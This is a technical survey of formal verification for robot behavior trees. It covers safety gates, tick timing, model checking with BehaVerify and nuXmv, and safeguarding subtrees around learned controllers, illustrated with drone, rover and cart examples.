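Two actions can also overlap for a moment. In the small drone tree that lands on a low battery, the battery reading can recover during the descent, so that the next tick reaches the flying action. A reactive fallback halts the landing only after it has ticked the flying action and that action has returned "running", so both actions briefly send commands. Ghiorzi and colleagues list this as an open problem and would like the tree's own rules to prevent it. The reactive fallback in ROS's copy of BehaviorTree.CPP also ticks first and halts afterwards. In Sprague and Ögren's mathematical model, however, exactly one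 leaf is in control in any state, so a proof in that model cannot reveal the overlap. Switching from flying to landing is safer here, because the failed sequence halts the flight before the fallback reaches the landing.

### From the sensor reading to the motor

A reactive gate can respond only when the tree is ticked. *Behavior Trees in Action* (2020) notes that the libraries simulate reactivity by running the tree often enough, rather than building in true reactivity. In the battery example, the gate worked, but the charge still fell to 15 percent in flight because the check at tick three passed at exactly 20 percent and the charge dropped 5 points before the next check. If the drone must never fly below 20 percent, the threshold has to be at least 25 percent, plus 5 points for each further tick the drone needs to stop.

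The total delay is the sum of the age of the sensor reading, the wait for the next tick, and the time the action takes to stop. Suppose the work area sensor's reading can be 0.2 seconds old, the tree ticks every 0.1 seconds, as in Ingrand's drone experiments, and the saw blade needs 0.5 seconds to stop. Someone walking at 1.5 meters per second covers 1.2 meters in those 0.8 seconds, so the sensor has to monitor an area extending at least 1.2 meters beyond the reach of the blade.

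Colledanchise and colleagues include such a margin. Their robot heads back to the charger when its battery reading reaches 30 percent, although the requirement is only that the reading never falls below 20 percent. They assume that 10 points are enough to reach the charger from anywhere, but those points also have to cover the delays.

Blackboard values can also change within a tick. If the leaf that measures the battery comes after the gate in the sequence, the gate tests the value from the previous tick. Serbinowska and colleagues' tool BehaVerify gives a variable a numbered stage for each point in the tick at which it may change, so a property can refer to the value that the gate used.

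### The properties to verify

The guard formula describes a single tick. A model checker can search whole runs, including memory and halting, but the user must specify the right properties to check. In the formulas below, one step is one tick, and "flying" means the flight is still under way at the end of the tick.

| Property | Formula (CTL) |
|---|---|
| The action runs only when the gate's condition holds | AG (fly gets a tick → battery at least 20%) |
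| The gate can be reached | EF (gate gets a tick) |
| The action can be reached | EF (fly gets a tick) |
| A failed gate halts the action | AG (gate fails → not flying) |
| The gate can fail during the action | EF (flying and EX gate fails) |

EX means that the property holds in at least one possible next step. If the drone may take one more tick to stop, the right side of the fourth formula becomes "not flying, or not flying at the next tick".

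The first formula alone is not enough because it can be trivially true. In Sequence(battery at least 20%, battery below 10%, fly), the two conditions can never both hold, so the drone never flies and the formula is true in every state. The third formula is false for this tree, which reveals the mistake. The second formula detects gates in dead branches. For example, in Fallback(hover, Sequence(battery, fly)), no tick reaches the battery check if hovering never fails.

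The last formula likewise checks that the fourth is not vacuously true. In a sequence with memory, nothing ticks the battery check during the flight, so it cannot fail, and "a failed gate halts the action" is true but useless. The first formula rejects this tree if it refers to the battery itself, but not if it is written as "the gate has not failed".

Proving that the tree checks the gate before the action also doesn't show that the gate controls the action. Serbinowska and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that if two nodes both run in a tick, the order of the tree already determines which comes first, so there is nothing to prove. The trees with the inverted gate, the parallel gate and the forced success all check the battery before flying.

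Some tools accept only LTL, which cannot directly express that a state is reachable. Ingrand's tool therefore tests the opposite claim, that no run ever reaches the state, and a counterexample shows that the state is reachable. It does this automatically for every node to find out whether the node can finish, succeed, fail, return running or be halted. For a gate, the counterexample is also a useful illustration because it is a complete run in which the gate's check takes place.

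A misplaced bracket can make a property trivial too. Ingrand wanted to prove that the drone tries to land whenever the battery is critical. The formula should have the form G (critical → F landing), but as printed in the paper it has the form (G critical) → F landing, where G ("always") covers only the first half. Under the usual reading rules, the printed formula means that if the battery is critical at every moment of the run, the drone eventually tries to land. The battery starts out good, so the first half is false in every run and the formula is true whatever the drone does. The tool confirmed the formula in a thousandth of a second, on a model with about 49 million states.

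Ingrand also proved a version with a time limit, in which a critical battery leads to a landing attempt within two ticks. This version does not have that problem, and its proof took 49 seconds. But the time limit starts only when the node that measures the battery finishes, so the property does not cover a tick that skips the measurement, as in the run that Serbinowska and colleagues found.

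## What can a model checker prove about a tree?

A model checker searches a mathematical model of the tree, its blackboard and whatever part of the world the property being checked refers to. It can prove that no run of this model breaks the property. Whether the property also holds for the robot depends on how closely the model matches the robot.

### From a tree to a transition system

A behavior tree alone is not enough for a proof. The small drone's tree shows that a battery check comes before the flight, but not how fast the battery drains. In their 2024 paper, Serbinowska and colleagues therefore defined *stateful behavior trees*, which combine a tree with its blackboard variables, its environment variables and the rules for how they all change. Leaves change the blackboard during a tick, and the environment changes between ticks.

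A state of this model assigns one value to every variable. A transition leads from the state before a tick to a state after both the tick and the environment's update. If the rules allow several outcomes from a state, it has a transition for each, and the checker follows all of them. The states and transitions form a transition system.

Two variables are enough for the small drone: the charge, from 0 to 100 percent, and the action that the tree chose last, which is "none", "fly" or "land". Suppose the charge falls by one or two points per tick. With the check "battery above 20%", some of the transitions are:

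| State before the tick | Battery check | Tree chooses | Possible states after the tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23%, none | succeeds | fly | 22% or 21%, fly |
| 22%, fly | succeeds | fly | 21% or 20%, fly |
| 21%, fly | succeeds | fly | 20% or 19%, fly |
| 20%, fly | fails | land | 19% or 18%, land |

This model has at most 101 × 3 = 303 states. To test an invariant, the checker starts from the initial state and repeatedly adds every state one transition away until no new states appear. The invariant "whenever the drone flies, the battery is above 20%" is false, because a tick that starts at 22% can end with the drone flying at 20%. If the check requires more than 22%, the invariant holds, because a tick that results in flying then starts with at least 23% and ends with at least 21%.

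BehaVerify does the same for larger trees. The user writes the tree, the rules of the environment and the properties in one file. BehaVerify translates this file into the input language of the model checker nuXmv, which confirms each property or returns a counterexample. BehaVerify can draw the counterexample as a series of pictures, one per tick, showing the tree and the result of every node. It also accepts leaves that contain neural networks, and it can generate runtime monitors.

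nuXmv does not have to list the states one by one. It can store a whole set of states as a binary decision diagram, a compact way of writing a logical formula, and compute the successors of the entire set at once. This makes models with millions of states manageable, provided that the sets have enough structure to compress well.

### One transition per tick

The most obvious way to model a tick is to make every visit to a node a transition of its own. Serbinowska and colleagues illustrate the cost with their grid drone, which moves one square at a time in any direction:

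```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── Condition: drone is at its goal
│   └── Action: request a new goal
└── Action: pick a direction
```

Suppose the drone starts at its goal. The tree requests a new goal in the first tick and picks a direction in the second. Each tick makes seven node visits, some on the way back up the tree, and then the environment changes. This naive encoding takes 15 transitions to represent just these two actions. The checker must also store which node is active and what each leaf has returned.

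BehaVerify avoids this with *fastforwarding*, which computes the result of the whole tick in one transition. The difficulty is that a variable can change several times during a tick. In the grid drone, requesting a goal clears the chosen direction, and picking a direction sets it. BehaVerify therefore gives the variable a numbered stage for each node that might change it, in the order in which the tick would reach those nodes:

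- direction₀ is the value at the start of the tick.
- direction₁ is "none" if "request a new goal" gets a tick, and otherwise equals direction₀.
- direction₂ is north, south, east or west if "pick a direction" gets a tick, and otherwise equals direction₁.

Each action's guard formula is the condition under which it gets a tick. "Request a new goal" gets a tick when the drone is at its goal, and "pick a direction" gets one when it is not. After substitution, the whole tick reduces to a single rule that sets the direction to "none" if the drone is at its goal and to any of the four directions otherwise. The two ticks now take two transitions.

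Most stages add no variables to the model. When a leaf adds one to a counter, for example, the tool writes "counter + 1" wherever the model uses the new value. The tool does have to add a variable for a free choice, because no formula determines its outcome. In one comparison in the 2024 paper, letting updates choose freely raised the number of possible states from 2²³ to 2⁸⁰.

Fastforwarding compresses the model without dropping any run that would break the property, because the definition of a stateful behavior tree counts only the values between ticks as states. A property therefore cannot refer to moments within a tick. A tick contains no loops and runs each node at most once, in an order set by the tree, so a finite formula can always describe its result.

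Preserving the runs would be enough for LTL, but CTL formulas also depend on which futures remain possible at each point, so the encoding must also preserve where the free choices occur. It does, because every choice within a tick becomes a branch of that tick's single transition. Two models are *bisimilar* when each can match every step of the other and continue matching from there. Bisimilar models satisfy the same LTL and CTL formulas. In the tests, both encodings also gave the same verdict wherever the naive one finished.

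The user still has to name the right stage. Suppose one leaf sets a saw's speed to fast and a later leaf in the same tick sets it to slow. A property requiring the speed to be slow at the end of the tick holds, even though the saw may have briefly received the fast setting. To rule out that fast setting, the property must refer to the earlier stage. The operator X ("next") needs no such care because it always means the next tick.

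### Why variables matter more than nodes

In their 2026 paper, Serbinowska and colleagues measured what fastforwarding contributes by running BehaVerify with and without it on the same trees. They used a family of artificial trees that grow from 11 to 2,055 nodes, a laptop processor and a limit of five minutes per check. The times are in seconds:

| Nodes | CTL, fastforwarding | CTL, naive | LTL, fastforwarding | LTL, naive |
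|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 135 | 0.06 | 4.62 | 1.31 | 35.49 |
| 263 | 0.11 | 53.03 | 4.27 | over 300 |
| 519 | 0.24 | over 300 | 13.62 | over 300 |
| 2,055 | 2.24 | over 300 | 153.65 | over 300 |

The naive encoding failed on LTL properties from 263 nodes on, and on both kinds of property from 519. LTL properties take longer to check with either encoding. A checker usually handles an LTL formula by building a second machine that accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula, then searching the combined states of the model and this machine for a run that both allow.

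The number of possible states explains the difference between the encodings. At 263 nodes, the naive model has about 2²²⁷ possible states, most of them unreachable, while the fastforwarded model has 1,032. A state in the fastforwarded model holds only the variables and the free choices. Formulas compute each node's result from these, so adding a node adds states only if it introduces a new variable or choice.

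The artificial trees are large but easy to check, because their entire memory is one counter and one true-or-false variable. The largest tree has only 8,200 possible states. We can infer little from those numbers about a robot whose state includes its position, battery level and goal.

The grid drone's tree has only five nodes, but the drone has four coordinates that each range from 0 to 19, a direction with five possible values, and a true-or-false flag. That allows 20⁴ × 5 × 2 = 1.6 million combinations. On a grid twice as wide and twice as high, the same five nodes allow 25.6 million. Serbinowska and colleagues had already seen this effect in their 2022 paper, where verifying an underwater vehicle's controller took longer as they widened the variables' ranges, although the tree stayed the same.

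Nodes with memory also add states, because the model has to store where each one will resume. A realistic drone controller called *drone3* has more than 30 nodes, several of them with memory, and BehaVerify took 87 seconds to prove that the drone stays within its height limit. That is almost 40 times as long as the CTL check of the tree with 2,055 nodes. Serbinowska and colleagues then rewrote the controller in a reactive style and moved what the nodes remembered onto the blackboard. The number of reachable states fell from about 7.5 million to about 95,000, and the same proof took half a second.

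A language model may generate a tree with more nodes than a person would, but the extra checks and branches add little computation to verification as long as they use existing variables. The amount of computation depends more on how finely the person who writes the environment model divides the battery level and the map.

### The drone that stopped checking its battery

Drone3 comes from Ingrand's 2025 paper. It surveys an area with a camera, and one branch handles the battery, which can be good, low or critical:

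```
Sequence with memory
├── Fallback with memory
│   ├── ForceFailure: measure battery
│   ├── Condition: battery not critical
│   └── ForceFailure: land
├── Condition: battery not critical
└── Fallback with memory
    ├── Condition: battery good
    └── Action: fly to charging station
```

The forced failure after the measurement only makes the fallback move on to the condition. If the battery is critical, the fallback moves on to the landing. If the battery is low, the first two children of the sequence succeed and the drone flies to the charging station. If the battery is good, the branch succeeds and a reactive sequence above it continues the survey.

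Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt this tree in BehaVerify and stated a property about priority: whenever the main branch is active and the battery is critical, the landing action is active too. nuXmv found that the property is false. The failure needs only two ticks:

| Battery | What the branch does | Landing action |
|---|---|---|
| low | measures the battery, passes both checks, starts the flight to the charging station | no tick |
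| critical | resumes the flight to the charging station | no tick |

The flight is still running, so on the next tick the sequence resumes it and skips the measurement and both checks. The drone keeps flying toward the charging station on a critical battery, and the tree will not measure the battery again until the flight succeeds or fails. Although the reactive sequence above ticks the battery branch every time, it doesn't prevent this, because the branch itself determines where to resume.

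In the code that Ingrand printed for this sequence, as in the BehaVerify translation, if the third child returns running, the next tick starts with that child. The translation therefore did not introduce the fault, although the two tools treat sequences differently and the copy is not exact.

Ingrand had verified the tree without finding the failure. Serbinowska and colleagues explain that his original specification didn't require the tree to check the battery. The landing property he proved applies only after a measurement, so it doesn't cover this run.

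His model of the battery would also have hidden the failure. In his tree format, a variable such as the battery level changes only when a node sets it, and he lists variables that change by themselves as future work. While the tree skips the measurement, the battery in the model stays low, however long the flight lasts. The underlying formal language allows variables to change by themselves, so a checker could find the fault there too if the model let the battery drain between measurements.

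The time needed for checking may also have mattered. Ingrand's tools took 76 minutes to build the set of reachable states on a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory. When Serbinowska and colleagues ran those tools with a five-minute limit, the tools timed out even on the height property. They may still be able to prove it given more time, since Ingrand proved a similar property in about four minutes once he had the states. Serbinowska and colleagues attribute their discovery to fast checks and properties that are easy to write, which let them try more properties. Someone still has to think of the missing property, and that is more likely when each check is quick.

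### A rover in a storm and a train with a stale flag

Several tools have checked two smaller examples, so their verdicts can be compared. The first example, from *A Framework for Formal Verification of Behavior Trees With Linear Temporal Logic* (Biggar and Zamani, 2020), is a Mars rover that charges its battery with solar panels and has to fold them in a storm. The requirement is that the hibernation node succeeds whenever there is a storm. BehaVerify found this false because the tree gives low power priority over hibernation. If the battery is low when the storm arrives, the tree deals with the battery and never responds to the storm.

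Ingrand checked directly whether the rover can be in a storm with its panels unfolded, and found that it can. His tools built the roughly 20,000 states in half a second. Each branch of the rover's tree is sensible by itself. The fault is in their order, and a language model also changes that order when it inserts a new branch above an existing one.

In the train example, the speed must be zero whenever either of two flags, s and d, is set. BehaVerify found a run that breaks this rule because nothing ever resets s, so the train moves off while s is still set for a condition that was true earlier. Ingrand also modeled the example, which he describes as a train that moves with a door open, and got the same verdict as the tool with which it was introduced. A "check passed" entry on the blackboard can become outdated in the same way.

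### Searching for one broken dependency

A search can take much less computation if it looks for only one kind of mistake. For *Planning for Automated Testing of Implicit Constraints in Behavior Trees* (2023), Köckemann, Calisi and colleagues worked with Magazino, a German company whose robots pick goods from warehouse shelves. In Magazino's trees, one node may estimate an object's position and a node in a distant branch may use that estimate. The tree does not show this dependency, so a designer can easily create a route that reaches the second node without running the first.

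Their tester uses an automated planner, a program that looks for a sequence of steps from a starting situation to a goal. The starting situation is a tree that has not run yet. The permitted steps are those the tree can take, such as a leaf failing or a fallback moving on to its next child. The goal is the error, in which a node is running but the data it needs do not exist. If the planner reaches this goal, its plan is a counterexample that lists the steps that lead to the error.

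Before each search, the tester simplifies the tree by replacing any branch that neither produces nor uses the data in question with a single leaf that may succeed or fail. Only the result of such a branch can affect the route, so the replacement doesn't change the answer, and it makes the counterexample shorter.

Köckemann and colleagues evaluated the tester on 800 random trees for each of three mixtures of node types. The largest tree in the basic mixture had 3,463 nodes, and almost every test took less than a second. The tester also found a few minor cases of missing input in trees that Magazino already used. Several hundred robots ran those trees every day, so serious errors would have been surprising. However, Köckemann and colleagues report that such bugs often reach deployed robots and go unnoticed for days or weeks, because they are in branches that run only in unusual situations.

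The tester can check a safety gate if the user treats "battery checked" as data that the battery condition produces when it succeeds and that the flight requires. In the tree with the ungated retry, Fallback(Sequence(battery, fly), Retry(fly)), the planner would find a route that skips the gate once someone has added the steps for a retry node. The battery check fails, so the sequence fails, the fallback moves on to Retry(fly), and the second "fly" runs without the "battery checked" data.

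However, the tester follows each node from start to result once and does not tick the tree again from the root. The data remain available after the battery check succeeds, so the tester cannot distinguish a gate that checks on every tick from one that checks only before takeoff. It would not have found the failure in drone3. Köckemann and colleagues accept this kind of limit in exchange for speed and name more complex properties as future work.

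A result for one branch can also be wrong for the whole tree. In a fragment of a Magazino tree, the tester correctly reported that a node could run without its input, but in the complete tree a parent node supplied that input. Similarly, a branch that looks ungated may sit behind a safety gate higher in the tree.

### What the other tools can express

Several other tools verify behavior trees before they run. They differ in the properties they accept and in what they leave out:

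| Tool or method | How it represents the tree | What it can prove | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BehaVerify | one transition per tick | invariants, LTL, CTL | parallel children take turns; single nodes have no duration |
| BT2Fiacre | one timed process per node | invariants, LTL, CTL, time limits | the number of states grows quickly |
| MoVe4BT | communicating timed processes | LTL, time limits | properties cannot mention variables |
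| BT2BIP | one automaton per node | invariants, LTL | no CTL, no time limits |
| BTCompiler | a translation written with a proof assistant | properties of node results | two children per node, no blackboard |
| ArcadeBT | logical rules for reachable states | safety properties | tests with at most 18 nodes |
| Event-B | events that change a state | invariants | no parallel nodes or decorators; translation by hand |
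| Biggar and Zamani | LTL formulas | LTL | true-or-false variables only |

Most of the entries for the first four tools come from a comparison by BehaVerify's own developers. Each tool uses a different input format and different rules for nodes, so Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt each competitor's published examples in BehaVerify.

Ingrand's tool BT2Fiacre gives every node its own process and state, and considers the different orders in which parallel nodes can act. The standard Nav2 tree for driving to a destination has only 23 nodes, but its model has about 172 million states and took 96 minutes to build. In return, the tool can prove statements with deadlines. Ingrand also used it to check his versions of Nav2's special nodes one at a time. For example, he proved that when the repair step of a Recovery node fails, the Recovery node fails too. A library developer needs to do this only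 once per type of node.

MoVe4BT lets users draw the tree and state its properties in a graphical editor. Users can also give each node an execution time. But a gate property such as "the drone never flies below 20 percent charge" has to refer to the charge, and according to Serbinowska and colleagues, MoVe4BT's properties cannot refer to variables. A user would have to add a condition node that tests the charge and write the property about that node's result. In Serbinowska and colleagues' 2024 tests with 50 to 20,000 nodes, BehaVerify was about a hundred times as fast as MoVe4BT. BehaVerify cannot assign durations to single nodes, but a designer can count ticks in an extra blackboard variable.

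BT2BIP, the tool that accompanies *Enabling Behaviour Tree Verification via a Translation to BIP* (2024), also translates each node separately, turning it into an automaton. The tree's edges become rules for how neighboring automata may interact. The paper includes a proof that the translation is correct. If it were wrong, every later result would be about a different tree. Ingrand acknowledges that his own translator may contain bugs.

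ArcadeBT writes rules of the form "if the system can be in this state, it can also be in that one" and uses a solver to check whether the rules ever lead to a bad state. Such solvers can handle ranges of numbers without listing every value. The method suits properties like "the drone never flies on a critical battery" but not ones like "the drone eventually lands".

Event-B relies on proof instead of a search through states. In *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B*, Tadiello and Troubitsyna (2022) describe a system as a set of events and prove that an invariant holds at the start and that no event can break it. They start with an abstract description of nodes and refine it first into a tree, then into a behavior tree with rules for ticks, and finally into one particular behavior tree. Most of the proof work is in the general steps, so a user can reuse it for other trees.

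Their example is a robot that approaches a wall from ten meters away. A sequence checks that the wall is at least five meters away and then moves the robot one meter closer. The invariant is that the distance never falls below three meters. The move alone could break the invariant, because a robot at three meters would end up at two. The proof uses the guard formula to rule this out. The sequence ticks the move only after the check succeeds, so the robot is at least four meters away when it stops.

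Placing the wall a thousand meters away does not make a proof of this kind harder, but it may give a model checker more states to cover. But a user has to enter every tree by hand, number its nodes and describe each leaf. Tadiello and Troubitsyna plan a tool to import trees from existing libraries. Without one, the method is too slow for trees that a language model writes in seconds. An invariant also cannot show that the gate ever opens.

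Biggar and Zamani translate the tree into LTL and aim to preserve its modularity, so that engineers can keep reusing branches. Their variables can only be true or false, so "battery above 20%" becomes a single variable, and the proof cannot represent the charge as it falls.

### What a proof takes for granted

BehaVerify assumes that every node returns a status immediately, even if that status is only `running`. If a programmer writes a leaf that waits for the camera to respond, the whole tree waits and no gate is ticked, so the robot keeps driving unchecked. The proof is still valid for the model, but it doesn't cover this case because the model contains no such pause.

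The assumption that the environment doesn't change during a tick also means the model omits the short gap between a check and the action that follows it. In a real workshop, a person can step up to the saw between the work area check and the command that starts the blade, and even a reactive gate detects this only on the next tick.

An exhaustive check is guaranteed to finish only if the tree's variables have finite ranges. Serbinowska and colleagues proved in 2024 that a stateful behavior tree with unbounded whole numbers can compute anything a Turing machine can, so no program can decide every property of such trees. BehaVerify can pass unbounded numbers to another part of nuXmv, but it then can't check CTL properties.

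Finite ranges usually involve rounding, and rounding in the wrong direction can hide a violation. Suppose the drone may fly only with a charge of at least 20 percent, and the model rounds the charge to the nearest multiple of five. A real charge of 18 percent becomes 20, so the model accepts a flight that the rule forbids. Rounding down is safe for this gate. For motor temperature, the model should round up, because the limit is a maximum.

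The hardest assumption to check is that the environment in the model behaves like the real one. A proof that something never happens remains valid if the model allows everything the real environment can do and more. For example, if the charge can fall by up to five points per tick in the model but never falls by more than two in reality, a proof that the drone never flies on a low battery still holds. The extra runs can only produce false alarms. But they can produce a false proof that something is possible, such as "the drone can reach its goal", because the run that reaches the goal may exist only in the model.

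A model that allows too little is worse. In the small model at the start of this section, the charge only falls, so a checker would prove that a drone that has begun to land never takes off again. But a real battery reading can recover during the descent, as in the first drone example, and the same tree then sends the drone back into the air. The checker misses this because the environment model has no line that lets the charge rise.

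Some variables describe only what the tree commands. To prove that his drone never flies higher than six meters, Ingrand showed that a variable for the flight level never exceeds three, at two meters per level. This result covers only the waypoints the tree sends to the drone. The model doesn't include wind gusts or altimeter faults, which could still send the drone higher.

Finally, the robot's software has to follow the same rules as the model. Ingrand runs the formal model itself on the robot in place of a behavior tree library, with the real actions attached to its leaves. BehaVerify generates Python and Haskell versions of the tree from the file it verifies, and its developers check both for differences in behavior from the nuXmv model. A team that verifies a tree in BehaVerify and then rewrites it by hand for another library has neither safeguard, so a sequence that checks the battery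 on every tick in the model may check it only once in flight.

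## Can a tree stay safe when one part cannot be trusted?

A model checker needs a rule for what each leaf does. Nobody can write one by hand for a neural network that steers a drone, or for a language model that chooses the drone's next action. The tree may still be safe, whatever the untrusted part does, if another part takes over in time. In the results below, the tree's structure is fixed and only the behavior of one part is unknown.

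### A subtree that guards the rest

Colledanchise and Ögren (2014), in *How Behavior Trees Modularize Robustness and Safety in Hybrid Systems*, describe a drone with a very simple tree:

```
Sequence
├── Guarantee altitude above 1000 ft
└── Perform mission
```

The altitude part returns success while the drone is high enough. Otherwise it returns running and makes the drone climb, which a condition would not do. The mission gets a tick only when the drone is high enough, so programmers can extend the mission without touching the safety-critical part. The sequence has to be reactive, so that every tick reaches the altitude part first.

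The proof treats the robot and its surroundings as a single point in a space of possible states. On each tick, the subtree in control moves the point by one step. Three definitions describe what a protecting subtree must do:

- A subtree is *safe* if it never enters the unsafe region from any starting state in a given set I.
- It is *finite-time successful* if, from every state in some region, it reaches its success region within a fixed time and stays inside the region on the way.
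- It is *safeguarding* with step length d if it has both properties and I contains every reachable state that is just outside its success region, up to a distance of d.

If the first child of a sequence is safeguarding with step length d, and the second child never moves the state by d or more in one tick, the whole sequence is safe, whatever else the second child does. The second child runs only while the state is in the first child's success region. If a step takes the state out of that region, the step was shorter than d, so the state is in I, and from there the first child never moves it into the unsafe region.

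In their book, Colledanchise and Ögren apply this to a robot that must not run out of battery. The robot is never more than 100 units of distance from its charger and uses 0.1 percentage points of charge per unit. The protecting subtree takes over at 20 percent and sends the robot back to the charger. If the other tasks use less than 5 points per tick, the subtree always takes over with more than 15 percent left. The trip uses at most 10 points, so the robot arrives with at least 5 percent. But if a task could use 12 points in one tick, the subtree might take over with little more than 8 percent left, and the robot could stop almost 20 units short of the charger.

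The other tasks therefore have to stay within two limits, one on the charge they use per tick and one on the distance from the charger. A designer has to enforce both from outside the task, for example with a power limiter and a fence, because an untrusted task might exceed them.

The limit on step length also excludes irreversible actions. A drone that drops a package on someone goes from safe to unsafe in one step, before any controller can take over. Such an action needs an ordinary safety gate in front of it. The protecting subtree must also not depend on any blackboard value that the untrusted part can overwrite, or a faulty task could prevent it from detecting a low battery.

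### Adding a learned controller

A protecting subtree keeps the robot out of danger but doesn't get the task done. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, consider a designer who already has a reliable controller based on a model of the robot. The designer would like to use a learned controller that is often more efficient but comes with no guarantees. Their tree combines the two with a safety controller:

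```
Reactive sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── Condition: far enough from danger
│   └── Action: safety controller
├── Fallback
│   ├── Condition: time left
│   └── Action: model-based controller
└── Action: learned controller
```

The learned controller runs as long as the robot is far enough from danger and has time left. If time runs out before it reaches the goal, the model-based controller finishes the job. The theorem says that the whole tree avoids the unsafe region and reaches the goal in finite time if:

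- the safety branch is safeguarding with step length d, and the other two controllers respect that step length
- the model-based controller reaches the goal within a fixed time from every state in some region B
- the learned and model-based controllers have the same goal
- the safety branch returns success exactly in B and in the goal.

Avoiding the unsafe region requires only the first of these conditions. The last one prevents deadlock. If the safety branch returned success in a smaller region, it could interrupt the model-based controller on its way to the goal and repeatedly push the robot back. If it returned success in a larger region, the model-based controller might have to start from a state where it doesn't work.

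An exact match between two regions is hard to achieve and verify, so Sprague and Ögren also prove a version with two boundaries. The safety controller takes over at the outer boundary and returns control only inside the inner one. The region from which the model-based controller works then only has to lie between them. The robot that charges to 100 percent before going back to work uses the same idea.

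### An example on a line

Suppose a robot on a platform has to get at least 8 meters away from the edge. Its state is its distance from the edge, and it falls off at zero. The learned controller moves it by less than 0.5 meters per tick in either direction. The safety controller moves it 0.2 meters away from the edge per tick, and the model-based controller moves it 0.1 meters toward the goal. In the worst case, the learned controller always heads for the edge in steps of 0.49 meters:

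| Tick | Safety controller takes over below 1 m | Safety controller takes over below 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1.40 m | 1.40 m |
| 1 | learned: 0.91 m | learned: 0.91 m |
| 2 | safety: 1.11 m | learned: 0.42 m |
| 3 | learned: 0.62 m | learned: −0.07 m, off the platform |
| 4 | safety: 0.82 m | |
| 5 | safety: 1.02 m | |

The takeover distance must be at least 0.5 meters, the longest step the learned controller can take. At 1 meter, the robot goes back and forth but never falls. If the distance is only 0.4 meters, the safety controller never gets a tick because the gate in front of it reacts too late, even though the safety controller itself works perfectly.

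The time condition ends the alternation between the learned controller and the safety controller. If the learned controller has 600 ticks, the safety controller then needs at most 3 ticks to bring the robot back to 1 meter, and the model-based controller needs at most 70 to reach 8 meters. The robot therefore reaches its goal within 673 ticks, even if the learned controller always steers it toward the edge of the platform.

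This robot can stop instantly, but a real one has momentum, so the state must include its speed, and the takeover must happen early enough for it to brake. Sprague and Ögren work this out for a cart that moves along a track to swing a hanging pole upright. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates the cart as hard as it can from the center toward the end of the track. If the cart can brake as hard as it accelerates, it must start braking no later than halfway between the center and the end.

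For example, suppose a cart starts from rest at the center of a track that ends 4 meters away, and it accelerates and brakes at 1 meter per second squared. At 2 meters it is moving at 2 meters per second and needs another 2 meters to stop. If the safety controller waited until 3 meters to brake, the cart would hit the end at 2 meters per second.

Even the halfway rule is slightly too late for a tree that runs in ticks. The calculation behind it comes from the later version of the paper, which describes control in continuous time and no longer includes a step length. With a tick every 0.1 seconds, the cart can accelerate for one more tick after reaching the limit, and would then need 4.41 meters of track. A team that applies the theorem to a ticking tree has to add this margin itself.

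The learned controller in this example is a small neural network trained on 354,918 pairs of states and commands from optimal swing-ups. The safety argument does not depend on this training and would also hold for an untrained network. However, the argument has a gap at the handover to the model-based controller. Once time has run out, the safety controller lets the cart use the whole track, because the model-based controller needs the room. The known limit on how far the model-based controller moves the cart holds when the cart starts at the center with the pole hanging still. If time runs out in the middle of the network's swing, the cart may be halfway to the end of the track and moving fast. The safety controller would then not react until the cart had reached the end. The tree could avoid this by returning the cart and pole to rest at the center before the handover.

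A designer can also have software correct the learned controller's commands rather than take over completely. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* describes how to do this with control barrier functions. The designer chooses a function that is zero at the boundary of the safe region and positive inside it, such as the distance to the edge. The software then limits how fast the robot may reduce this distance, and the limit shrinks near the edge. If the limit is half the remaining distance per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 meters per second from 4 meters away, but only 0.5 meters per second from 1 meter away. When the learned controller's command would exceed the limit, the software substitutes the closest permitted command. If several limits conflict, the software enforces as many as it can, in the tree's order of priority. This keeps the robot safe only if the designer has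 a good model of how the robot responds to commands, and if every state has at least one permitted command.

### Checking the tree and the network together

None of these protections shows whether the learned part works well. If the network is small, a designer can check this with a model checker by including the network in the model. *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification* (Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuro-symbolic behavior tree as one in which at least one leaf uses a neural network to determine what the leaf returns or to set a value on the blackboard.

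Most tools for verifying neural networks examine the network alone, for example by checking whether a small change in the input can change the output. A model checker can examine the closed loop, in which the network's chosen move changes the drone's position and the new position becomes part of the network's next input.

In their 2026 paper, Serbinowska and colleagues tested this with a drone on a grid of 10 by 10 squares, 22 of them obstacles. They trained two networks to replace a conventional route planner. The input is the position of the drone and of its goal, and the output is one of four directions or no move. One network was right on all its training data and the other on 99.95 percent, which is one mistake in 2,000 examples. BehaVerify and nuXmv then checked two properties:

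| Property | Network with 100% accuracy | Network with 99.95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The drone is never on an obstacle | proved in 0.87 seconds | proved in 0.95 seconds |
| The drone always reaches its goal eventually, unless the goal is on an obstacle | proved in 9.24 seconds | false, found in 33.15 seconds |

In the counterexample for the less accurate network, the drone stops and never reaches its goal. A wrong move that leaves the drone in place can cause this, because the network gets the same four numbers on the next tick and repeats the mistake. A test of single answers would count this as one wrong answer in thousands, even though the mistake repeats forever in the closed loop.

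High accuracy doesn't ensure that the obstacle property holds, either. In the 2025 experiments, Serbinowska and colleagues also checked deliberately flawed networks. One steered the drone into an obstacle, and another left it stuck. The effect of a mistake depends on where the drone makes it, which the accuracy figure doesn't measure.

### Ten thousand rows instead of a network

The verdicts are exact because the model checker looks up each of the network's moves in a table instead of analyzing its 1,000 neurons. The drone and its goal can each be in 100 places, so the network has 10,000 possible inputs. BehaVerify builds the table by running the network once on each input and recording the output.

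The amount of computation therefore depends on the number of inputs, not the size of the network. On a small grid, the 2025 paper compared the table with a method that reproduces the network's arithmetic inside the checker. For a network with 300 neurons, checking the obstacle property took 0.07 seconds with the table and over 150 seconds with the arithmetic.

But the table grows quickly. Adding the battery level, from 0 to 100 percent, as a fifth input would increase it from 10,000 rows to 1,010,000. On a larger grid with 6.25 million input combinations, nuXmv proved the obstacle property in 29 seconds, but after an hour Serbinowska and colleagues stopped the check of whether the drone always reaches its goal.

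They also tried a simplified version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The tree chooses one of five networks according to the last advice given to the pilot, so the model needs five tables. The check took less than a minute with about 110,000 inputs per network, but they aborted it after ten minutes when each network had about 457,000. They suspect the difficulty comes from having five tables that all set the same variable.

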